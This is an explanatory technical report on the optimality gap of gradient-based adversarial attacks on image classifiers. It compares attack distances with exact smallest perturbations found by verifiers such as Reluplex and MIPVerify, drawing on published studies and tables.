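# Optimality gaps as a measure of adversarial attack quality: how close gradient-based attacks come to the smallest possible perturbation

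## What an attack searches for and what an optimality gap is

An adversarial attack changes an input to a machine-learning classifier, usually very slightly, so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. Most of the research concerns images, where the attack changes the predicted label by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a curly-coated retriever that an image network classifies as a microwave after such a change. Researchers use attacks mainly to measure robustness. A model is robust if even the smallest change that fools it is large, so an attack that finds larger changes than necessary makes the model look safer than it is.

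An attack's optimality gap is how much larger its perturbation is than the smallest one that causes a misclassification, usually expressed as a percentage of the smallest. Papers that propose a new attack normally compare it with older attacks. This ranks the attacks but doesn't show whether the best one's perturbation is 1% or 100% larger than the smallest that would have worked.

The attacks in this report are gradient-based. They require full access to the model (the "white-box" setting) and use derivatives of its output with respect to the input to compute how to change that input.

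### The classifier, the loss and the size of a change

Let x be an input made of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the pixel intensities of an image, and let y be its correct class. The classifier computes a score f_j(x), called a logit, for each class j and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The attack adds a perturbation δ, which is also a list of n numbers, to x, and every value in x + δ must still be between 0 and 1.

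To know which way to push, an attack needs a quantity that varies smoothly, and this is the loss. One common choice is the difference of logits:

L(x, y) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), with the maximum over all classes j ≠ y

L is positive when the model classifies the input correctly, zero on the decision boundary and negative when another class scores higher than y. The other common choice is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy grows as p_y falls, so attacks try to lower L or raise the cross-entropy. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Everything below concerns untargeted attacks.

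The size of δ depends on the norm. The ℓ0 norm counts the coordinates that change, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is Euclidean length and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) the four values are 2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. A limit on ℓ0 permits large changes to a few pixels, while a limit on ℓ∞ permits small changes to every pixel. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 intensity scale. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly.

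### Two search problems

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to: predicted class of x + δ ≠ y, and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The value of this problem, the smallest distance at which the model fails on x, is written d* from here on. A fixed-budget attack takes a perturbation size ε as given and looks for a misclassification within it:

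minimise L(x + δ, y), subject to: ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) explains that gradient descent cannot solve the minimum-norm problem directly because the misclassification constraint is not differentiable. The predicted class is constant within regions of input space and changes abruptly between them, so its derivative gives no direction to follow. Rony and colleagues also give a geometrical reason. In the fixed-budget problem, both constraints concern δ alone, and the attack can return δ to the permitted region after each step with a simple projection. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε; for ℓ2, it shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. No comparably simple operation returns a point to the set of misclassified inputs, whose shape depends on the whole network.

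Replacing the label condition with L(x + δ, y) < 0 lets a gradient method use the constraint, but the problem remains hard. The loss is non-convex in the input, so there may be several local optima, as Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) note in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) call finding the smallest perturbation NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time as networks grow. They treat every practical attack as a heuristic and report that the attacks of their day sometimes drastically overestimated the smallest distance. The fixed-budget problem is also non-convex, so gradient descent can be run on it but isn't guaranteed to find the optimum.

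A fixed-budget attack can also produce a distance. Each run shows whether the attack succeeds at one ε, and repeated runs narrow down the smallest ε at which it succeeds. Cinà and colleagues double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have a lower and an upper limit, then bisect the interval between them, using ten runs in total. Both kinds of attack can then be compared with the same d*.

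### How the main families of attack work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input, then takes a single step that moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x' = x + ε · sign(∇CE(x, y)). Carlini and Wagner point out that its designers wanted speed and never meant it to produce minimal perturbations. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) found that FGSM perturbations on the image network GoogLeNet averaged 4.7% of the length of the image, against 0.19% for its own attack. Some of that difference arose because FGSM was given the same ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so the easily fooled images received far more perturbation than they needed.

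Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step of size α and, after each one, applies the projection Π to return to the permitted region: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇CE(xₜ, y))). It often starts from a random point within the budget, and evaluators run it from several such points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find significantly better maxima, though they did not rule out that isolated ones exist.

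By 2020 there was evidence against the conjecture. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed PGD's fixed step size for runs that levelled off too early, and proposed Auto-PGD (APGD), which adapts the step size. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points in the run. It halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the objective, or if the best value has stalled and the previous check left the step size unchanged. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. The average improvement was modest, with robust accuracy (the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack) at 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the PGD variant that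 most often did best. Replacing cross-entropy with a scale-free ratio of logit differences lowered robust accuracy under APGD to 48.53%, so in this test the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, still place APGD among the few attacks that consistently outperform the rest.

Penalty methods, the best known of which is the Carlini-Wagner attack, add the constraint to the objective. They minimise ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), where g is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, and c sets the weight of success against size. If c is too small, the image never leaves the correct class. If c is too large, the attack overshoots the boundary and the perturbation is larger than necessary. The best value differs from image to image, and Rony and colleagues found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.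 The attack therefore has to search for c. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of g, they ran 20 search rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each per image. The quality of the result differed by a factor of three between the best and worst versions. They attacked the same kind of model throughout, so this difference came from the attack.

DeepFool and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) both use linear approximations of the network. DeepFool makes one at the current point, uses a formula to find the nearest point on the approximate boundary, and steps there. It repeats this until the prediction changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the true boundary. It has no step that moves back towards the original image, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. FAB, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2019,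 projects both the current point and the original image onto the approximate boundary and continues from a weighted average of the two results. Each time it finds a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original. It ends with a short search along the line between the original and the misclassified point.

The last family of attacks adjusts the permitted perturbation size during the run. Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), an ℓ2 attack, takes a gradient step of fixed length and then rescales the perturbation to a radius ε. If the current point is adversarial, DDN multiplies ε by 1 − γ; otherwise, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ. This keeps the attack near the decision boundary, and one increase followed by one decrease still shrinks the radius, by a factor of 1 − γ². Rony and colleagues used DDN to attack 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, in under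 ten minutes, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours.

Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Each iteration sets the size limit ε, takes a gradient step on L and projects the result into that limit. Until it finds a misclassification, FMN estimates the remaining distance to the boundary from the loss and its gradient. Afterwards it shrinks or grows ε by small fractions that decay over the run. Pintor and colleagues expect it to settle on a good local optimum if the steps become small enough and the run is long enough, which is a weaker claim than reaching the global optimum. A later variant, *HO-FMN* (2024), begins with no size limit so that the attack can first explore freely.

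### What a successful attack proves

If an attack finds a perturbation of size d that makes the model misclassify the input, then the smallest such perturbation has size d* ≤ d. Every successful attack, however poor, therefore gives an upper bound on d*. A failed attack gives no bound, because there may be no adversarial example within the size searched, or the attack may have missed one. Carlini and Wagner contrast attacks, which give upper bounds on robustness, with proofs, which give lower bounds.

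The bound holds only if the returned input lies within [0, 1]ⁿ and fools the model in its final form, so both conditions need to be checked. Real images store whole-number intensities, and rounding to them can undo a very small perturbation, so Carlini and Wagner counted successes after rounding.

For a whole test set, robust accuracy at size ε is the share of inputs whose smallest distance d* exceeds ε. An attack gives a distance d that is never smaller than d*, so every input that is truly robust at ε survives the attack, but some inputs may survive only because the attack was too weak. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore either exact or too high. When Croce and Hein re-tested over 50 defended models in 2020 with a combination of attacks, 13 of them lost more than 10% of robust accuracy. A year later, Pintor and colleagues listed models with both the original claim and the best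 evaluation to date. One CIFAR-10 model had dropped from 62.5% to 59.5% at ε = 8/255, and an MNIST model by Mądry's group had dropped from 89.6% to 88.0% at ε = 0.3.

Plotting robust accuracy against perturbation size gives the robustness curve, which papers also call a security evaluation curve:

ρ(ε) = share of inputs with d > ε, where an input that the model already gets wrong has d = 0

The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. Stronger attacks produce lower curves, and the true curve, computed with d* instead of d, lies on or below all of them. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run because it finds a separate distance for each input, while a fixed-budget attack gives one point per run. The curve should reach zero at very large ε, because the attack could then turn the image into a quite different one. If it levels off above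 zero, the attack is usually broken or unsuited to the model.

### The relative gap

For a single input the optimality gap is

gap = (d − d*) / d*

The gap is zero when the attack has found a smallest perturbation, and 100% when its perturbation is twice as large as necessary. Dividing by d* removes the unit, so gaps can be compared between a fragile model with small distances and a robust one with large distances. Two kinds of input need separate treatment. If the model already misclassifies the input, d* is zero and the gap is undefined. If the attack finds no adversarial example, there is no finite d, and leaving such inputs out of the average without reporting it makes the attack look better than it is.

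The gap inflates measured robust accuracy. If an attack had the same gap g on every input, then d > ε would hold exactly when d* > ε / (1 + g), so the measured accuracy at ε would be the true accuracy at ε / (1 + g). With g = 25%, the accuracy reported at 8/255 would be the true accuracy at 6.4/255. Real gaps vary from input to input, so the measured accuracy curve is not simply the true curve with perturbation sizes scaled by a constant factor.

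The usual summary figures do not show how close an attack comes to the smallest possible perturbation. Cinà and colleagues make this point about the success rate at a chosen perturbation size and the median distance. In an invented example, an attack on four images returns distances of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, so its success rate at ε = 0.25 is 50% and its median distance is 0.25. Every gap is zero if these four distances are the smallest possible, but 100% if the smallest possible distances are half as large. The attack's output is the same in both cases, and so is anything computed from that output alone, including the mean and the entire robustness curve.

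An attack can report exactly the right success rate and still have large optimality gaps. Suppose the true distances are 0.05, 0.10, 0.26 and 0.30. Two of the four images are then vulnerable at 0.25, just as the attack reported, yet its gaps are 100%, 100%, 15% and 33%. The success rate reflects only whether each distance is above or below ε. It also depends heavily on the choice of ε, as Cinà and colleagues stressed in 2025, and an attack that does well at one ε may do badly at another.

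A reported gap is also only as accurate as the value used for d*. Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 that their rule for choosing c gave results within 5% of optimal in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%, where "optimal" meant the result of the same attack with the best value of c. Those percentages measure how much an imperfect c worsens the attack's result. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example could be well below what the attack finds with either value of c.

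### A linear classifier, where the optimum has a formula

In one case d* follows from a line of algebra. A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w · x + b and decides by the sign. A perturbation of size r in the ℓₚ norm can change w · x by at most r · ‖w‖_q, where q is the "dual" exponent with 1/p + 1/q = 1 (this is Hölder's inequality). To bring f to zero, r must therefore be at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, and some perturbation achieves exactly that:

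d* = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other. This perturbation lands exactly on the boundary, and any larger step in the same direction flips the decision. The formula ignores the limits of the input range, but they don't affect the example that follows.

For f(x) = w·x + b with w = (3, −4) and b = 0, the point x = (0.6, 0.2) gives f(x) = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. The weights have ℓ2 norm 5, ℓ1 norm 7 and ℓ∞ norm 4, so the smallest distances to the decision boundary are 1/5 in ℓ2, 1/7 in ℓ∞ and 1/4 in ℓ1. An attack that returns an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 has a gap of (0.25 − 0.20) / 0.20 = 25%. DeepFool would find the right direction in its first step and return an ℓ2 distance of 0.204, because it deliberately overshoots by 2%.

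Each norm has its own best perturbation here, and what is optimal in one norm can be well off in another:

| Perturbation | ℓ1 size (gap) | ℓ2 size (gap) | ℓ∞ size (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, +0.25), best in ℓ1 | 0.250 (0%) | 0.250 (25%) | 0.250 (75%) |
| (−0.12, +0.16), best in ℓ2 | 0.280 (12%) | 0.200 (0%) | 0.160 (12%) |
| (−1/7, +1/7), best in ℓ∞ | 0.286 (14%) | 0.202 (1%) | 0.143 (0%) |

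The attack with the 25% gap could have been an optimal ℓ1 attack whose perturbation was measured in ℓ2. The bottom row is the perturbation FGSM returns when ε is 1/7, so on a linear model even an attack as crude as FGSM finds the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation if ε is set correctly.

A deep network has no such formula because its slope changes from place to place. Many networks use ReLU activations, which make them piecewise linear, meaning that input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. At x, the formula gives the distance to where the boundary would be if the linear function in x's region applied everywhere. If that boundary point lies in another region, where the weights are different, the distance can be too large or too small. To be certain of d*, one has to rule out every region that could contain a closer boundary point, and the gradient at x gives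 no information about most of those regions. In networks with smooth activations, the boundary is curved, so the formula is only an approximation.

For deep networks, d* must therefore be obtained another way, and the value used for it is called the reference optimum. An exact solver, or complete verifier, can find the provably smallest distance for a given network and input if the network is small enough for the search to finish. A certified lower bound proves that no adversarial example exists within some distance, so d* lies between that distance and the best attack result. Researchers can also construct a problem whose smallest perturbation is known before any attack runs. A best-of-pool reference, which AttackBench uses for its score, is the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large collection has found for each input, and it may be larger than the true minimum.

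## Finding the true smallest perturbation with an exact solver

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within a chosen distance of an input or proves that none exists. Much of the work on these programs aims to certify networks for safety-critical uses such as aircraft control. They can also measure the smallest perturbation, d*, because their proofs give a lower bound on it, which attacks can't provide.

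The verifier works on a system of constraints. Some define each unit's value as a function of the previous layer. Others require every value of the changed input to lie between 0 and 1 and within r of its original value, where r is the ℓ∞ distance. The last constraint requires some class other than y to have a higher logit than y. Any input that satisfies all the constraints is an adversarial example within distance r, and if no input does, no such example exists. The softmax can be left out because it never changes which class ranks first.

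### Bisection

One run of the verifier settles one distance. To find d*, the researcher bisects between zero and the best distance an attack has found. Each run tests the midpoint. An adversarial example makes the midpoint the new upper limit, and a proof that there is none makes it the new lower limit. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used this procedure and stopped when the limits were less than 0.001 apart. Suppose an attack has returned an ℓ∞ distance of 0.042, and the true smallest distance, still unknown to the researcher, is 0.038:

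| Run | Distance tested | Result | d* now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | proof that none exists | 0.0210 and 0.0420 |
| 2 | 0.0315 | proof that none exists | 0.0315 and 0.0420 |
| 3 | 0.0368 | proof that none exists | 0.0368 and 0.0420 |
| 4 | 0.0394 | adversarial example | 0.0368 and 0.0394 |
| 5 | 0.0381 | adversarial example | 0.0368 and 0.0381 |
| 6 | 0.0374 | proof that none exists | 0.0374 and 0.0381 |

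The search ends after six runs and returns the upper limit, 0.0381, because an adversarial image exists at that distance. The attack's gap is 10.3% if d* is 0.0381 and 12.3% if it is 0.0374, so using the returned value can slightly understate the gap. Starting from a good attack result also saves time, since the same search would need ten runs from an upper limit of 1, the largest possible ℓ∞ change.

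The stopping width has to be small relative to d*. A width of 0.001 leaves an uncertainty of under 3% when d* is 0.038, but 20% when d* is 0.005, which could be larger than the optimality gap.

### How a solver handles a ReLU

A ReLU unit turns its input z into h = max(z, 0). This function has a kink at zero, so linear constraints alone can't describe it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z is certain to lie between l and u for every permitted input, with l negative and u positive, the unit becomes:

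h ≥ z,  h ≥ 0,  h ≤ u · a,  h ≤ z − l · (1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}

When a = 1, the first and last inequalities force h = z, and when a = 0, the second and third force h = 0, so each value of a corresponds to one side of the kink. Everything here is linear except that a must be a whole number, which is why the problem is called a "mixed-integer linear program".

The solver can also minimise the distance directly, without bisection. For ℓ∞, one extra variable must be at least as large as the change in every coordinate, and the solver minimises that variable. The ℓ1 norm needs one such variable per coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm makes the objective quadratic. Tjeng and colleagues point out that bisection gives the same distances.

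The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, which is fast to solve but allows outputs that the real network cannot produce. For a unit with l = −2 and u = 3, the true output at z = 0 is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to 1.2. If the relaxed program has no solution, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, makes one copy of the problem with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and repeats the process on each copy.

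With k undecided units, there can be up to 2ᵏ combinations, or about a million for 20 units. In practice the solver discards most of them early, but the problem is still NP-hard in the worst case. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves this for ReLU classifiers, using the fact that a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula. A fast exact attack would therefore also quickly solve logic problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

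Many units don't need the variable a. If u is zero or less, the unit outputs 0 for every permitted input, and if l is zero or more, it outputs z. Only units whose input can take either sign need a, and there are fewer of them when the permitted distance is smaller. Tight values of l and u also make the relaxed program more accurate. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.3, the false output allowed at z = 0 falls from 1.2 to 0.12.

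Tjeng and colleagues compute rough limits for each unit with interval arithmetic and run a slower linear program only for units that remain undecided. They also drop any class whose highest possible logit is below another class's lowest possible logit. When they computed the limits over all possible images instead of only those within the permitted distance, the mean time per image on one network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

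Their timings show how little the size of a network determines the cost:

| Network and training | ReLU units | Undecided units (mean) | Classes ruled out early (mean) | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
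| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Residual network on CIFAR-10, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s |

The permitted ℓ∞ change is 0.1 for the first four networks, which classify MNIST digits, and 8/255 for the last. Certified training optimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss, and adversarial training trains on attacked images. The first two networks have the same architecture, but the one with more undecided units takes almost 40 times as long to solve. The residual network is an exception, with by far the most undecided units but a short solving time. The solver could rule out most classes in advance for this network, which probably helped.

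### The Carlini-Wagner attack against proved optima

Carlini and colleagues were the first to use a verifier to measure how far an attack was from optimal. They used Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programs to ReLU constraints. They trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy, then trained a second version with the adversarial training method of Mądry's group. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on each of ten test images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes. This gave 90 cases per network and norm. In each case, they used Reluplex to search for the smallest perturbation, starting from the attack's result.

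| Network and norm | Cases solved | Attack, mean distance | Optimum, mean distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Plain, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from the third row because Reluplex solved so few cases. The ℓ1 searches were slower partly because they encode absolute values with an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

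These attacks were targeted, so each image has a smallest distance for each of the nine wrong classes. The untargeted d* is the smallest of these nine distances. If the attacker keeps the best of the nine results, the untargeted gap is at most the gap for the nearest class, so the averages in the table are not untargeted gaps.

The gaps varied widely around the averages. In many cases the optimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's perturbation, even on such a small network. When the relative gap was large for one target class, it tended to be large for the other classes of the same image too. For an image of the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the optima were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's perturbations. The 90 cases are therefore far from independent, and the effective sample size is closer to 10 than to 90. Anyone repeating the measurement would learn more from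 adding images than from adding target classes.

In the worst cases, Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had initially moved away from the nearest adversarial example and settled in a worse local minimum. When they moved the starting point slightly towards the known optimum, gradient descent converged to that optimum. They knew which direction to move only because the solver had already found the optimum. Taking random steps before the descent did not help significantly. Local minima are only one of several causes of failed searches.

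If random restarts, the usual remedy for local minima, keep returning nearly the same distance, the attack may be at the optimum, or all the restarts may be missing it. Carlini and colleagues interpret their averages as support for the Mądry group's hypothesis that gradient-based attacks find nearly everything there is to find. The averages fit that hypothesis, but the cases with 30% to 40% improvements do not.

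An attack that overestimates the smallest perturbation can still be good for comparing two networks. On the 35 ℓ∞ cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean smallest perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The factors are close because the attack's relative gap was about the same on both networks. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by an average of 12.8%.

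### What the 11.6% is relative to

Carlini and colleagues do not define "percent improvement". It could mean the reduction in distance divided by the optimal distance, (d − d*) / d*, which is the optimality gap, or divided by the attack's distance, (d − d*) / d. Their statement that the attack comes within 11.6% of the optimum fits the first reading, but their statement that some optima have 30% or 40% lower distortion than the attack's result fits the second.

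The second reading would make every gap larger. A saving of s as a share of the attack's distance corresponds to a gap of s / (1 − s):

| Saving as a share of the attack's distance | Optimality gap |
|---|---|
| 6.2% | 6.6% |
| 11.6% | 13.1% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 47% | 89% |

The paper's conclusion describes the attack as "within 6.6% to 13% of optimal". Those are the figures you get by converting 6.2% and 11.6% from percentages of the attack's distance to percentages of the smallest possible distance. This suggests that the original gaps were measured relative to the attack's distance, although the match could be a coincidence. The choice of base makes little difference to the averages but a considerable difference to the worst cases.

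The figure is also an average of percentages, which is not the same as the percentage difference between two averages. In the ℓ1 results for the adversarially trained network, the mean distances of 6.44 and 6.36 differ by only 1.3%, but the average improvement is 6.3%. Cases with small distances must have had the larger relative gaps, and they contribute little to the mean distance. A paper that reports a gap should state which of the two calculations it used.

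### What happens when timed-out cases drop out

The average of 11.6% on the plain network covers only the 38 cases that Reluplex finished. Carlini and colleagues also give an average of 6.0% over all 90 cases, using the smallest distance Reluplex had found when time ran out on the other 52. This is a lower limit on the true average, because an interrupted search could usually have found a smaller distance with more time.

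The two averages imply that the 52 unfinished cases had a mean attack distance of about 0.078, nearly twice that of the finished cases, and that Reluplex had improved on the attack by only about 1.9% when it stopped. So the finished cases are the ones with small distances, where the solver has a smaller region to search. Their average gap describes images close to the decision boundary, and the gap on the other images could be smaller or larger.

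On the adversarially trained network, Reluplex solved 81 cases, including 35 of the 38 it had solved on the plain network. The average improvement was 11.2% on those 35 and works out to 12.0% on the other 46. The cases that had been too hard on the plain network therefore had only slightly larger gaps here. This is only a hint about the plain network, because the gaps were measured on a different one.

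Anyone reporting an exact gap should therefore give the share of unsolved inputs and compare the attack's distances on solved and unsolved inputs. This comparison requires no further solver runs.

### PGD at fixed perturbation sizes

Tjeng and colleagues used their solver to find the exact robust accuracy of several networks and compared it with the result of PGD. Their verifier, MIPVerify, was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding smallest distances, and with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image it could process whole test sets. On four MNIST networks with the same small convolutional architecture, each trained for a different ε, it settled every test image:

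| ε | Wrong without an attack | Wrong under PGD | Wrong in truth | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the other three and counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. At ε = 0.1, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points, but it missed one in nine of the images that an attack could have made the network misclassify. At ε = 0.4, it missed more than two in five and overestimated robust accuracy by almost ten points.

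These figures are shares of missed images and can't be converted into distance gaps. PGD is far more likely to miss an image whose smallest adversarial distance, d*, is just below ε. If d* is 0.098 and PGD needs 0.101 to succeed, the image counts as a miss at ε = 0.1 although the gap is only 3%. Tjeng and colleagues explain that when d* is close to ε, few adversarial points lie within the budget, so a random start is unlikely to fall where gradient descent leads to one. They add that someone could exploit this by training a network whose nearest adversarial examples lie just inside ε, so that it looks robust under PGD at that ε when it isn't.

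When the solver reaches its time limit on some images, it gives a range for the error instead of an exact figure. On the network with one hidden layer of 500 units, it ran out of time on 16% of images, so the true error could be anywhere between 14.4% and 30.8%.

### Seven attacks and their pool on 18 networks

Marro and Lombardi made the largest comparison of attacks with exact distances. They designed three small architectures for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, and trained each in three ways: normally, adversarially with PGD, and adversarially with an additional penalty and pruning that make ReLUs easier for a solver to decide. The 18 networks have between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. Their accuracy is 84% to 96% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it is only 32% to 56%, far below that of a normal classifier, because larger networks would have been too slow to solve.

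Marro and Lombardi ran six attacks and random noise, all untargeted and in the ℓ∞ norm, on about 2,250 images per data set. The attacks included the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start, and the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from a heavily changed image that is already misclassified and follows the decision boundary towards the original. For attacks that need a fixed ε, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. They then ran MIPVerify, with the best attack result as a starting limit. The first run had 120 seconds, and if it found a solution without proving it optimal, a second run had up to two hours. The whole project took about 45,000 core-hours.

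The table shows how much each attack's mean distance exceeded the mean exact distance, averaged over the nine networks of each data set. The "strong" settings favour accuracy over speed, and the "balanced" settings use far fewer iterations for most attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 11.7% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
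| PGD | 11.0% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 22.6% | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| Brendel & Bethge | 18.5% | 18.7% | 508.7% | 50.6% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 21.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 44.4% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 522% | 1,207% | 1,618% |
| Best of all seven | 4.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

No attack is best on both data sets. DeepFool has the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 but comes fifth on MNIST under the strong settings, behind BIM and PGD.

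More computation did not always help either, so a gap measured with an exact solver applies only to an attack with particular settings. With the strong settings on CIFAR-10, the Brendel & Bethge attack ran for 5,000 iterations instead of 200 but finished much further from the optimum. Its step size was a hundred times smaller in those runs, so it probably never moved far enough from its distant starting point. BIM also used a tiny step size under the strong settings for CIFAR-10, and it found no adversarial example for 8% of images, which its 20.0% figure excludes.

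The pool, which keeps the closest adversarial example that any of the seven methods found for each image, came much nearer to the optimum than any single method did. Random noise and FGSM contributed almost nothing to it. Removing the Brendel & Bethge attack raised the pool's gap on MNIST under the strong settings from 4.1% to 6.8%, a larger increase than removing any other method caused. Although that attack's own average gap was high, it must have done well on images where the others did badly.

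Under the strong settings, the pool's average gap ranged from 1.5% to 8.8% across the MNIST networks and from 0.3% to 4.4% across the CIFAR-10 networks. For all six architectures, the gap was larger on the adversarially trained network than on the normally trained one. Carlini and colleagues instead found equal average gaps on their two networks, but they used only one attack and ten images. If the larger study's pattern holds generally, attacks slightly exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training, because they overstate the smallest perturbation by more on adversarially trained networks.

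Marro and Lombardi also found that a straight line predicts the true distance from the pool's distance almost perfectly. Under the strong settings, the average R², the share of variation the line explains, was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. An attack with a large gap can still be useful if the gap is predictable. If its distances were always 10% too large, they could be corrected exactly. But a high R² does not mean the gap is small. Under the strong settings on CIFAR-10, random noise had an R² of 0.91 even though its distances were on average 13 times the optimum.

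Unsolved cases affect this study too. Marro and Lombardi excluded images for which MIPVerify did not prove an optimum. These made up on average 12% of cases on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, but the share varied widely between networks. MIPVerify solved every case on one CIFAR-10 architecture but only 56% on a normally trained network of another. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty here. MIPVerify solved 95% of cases on a normally trained MNIST network with 79,510 parameters and 100 ReLUs, compared with 75% on one with 2,674 parameters and 256 ReLUs.

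The exact distances and the pool's adversarial examples form a public data set called UG100, and the networks are also public. A researcher can run a new ℓ∞ attack on the same networks and images, then compute its gap on every solved case without using a solver.

### What size of network a verifier can settle in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have improved a lot since Reluplex and MIPVerify. Their developers compete every year in VNN-COMP, where each task consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 25 sets of tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, still splits undecided units into two cases, but it replaces the linear program for each case with linear bounds passed through the network on a graphics processor, which is much faster. It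 uses a mixed-integer solver only for smaller networks.

Apart from the vision transformers, the image classifiers in the 2025 round were far larger than the networks on which Carlini and colleagues and Marro and Lombardi measured gaps:

| Task set | Parameters | Input values | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 | regular |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | regular |
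| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | regular |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | extended |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | extended |

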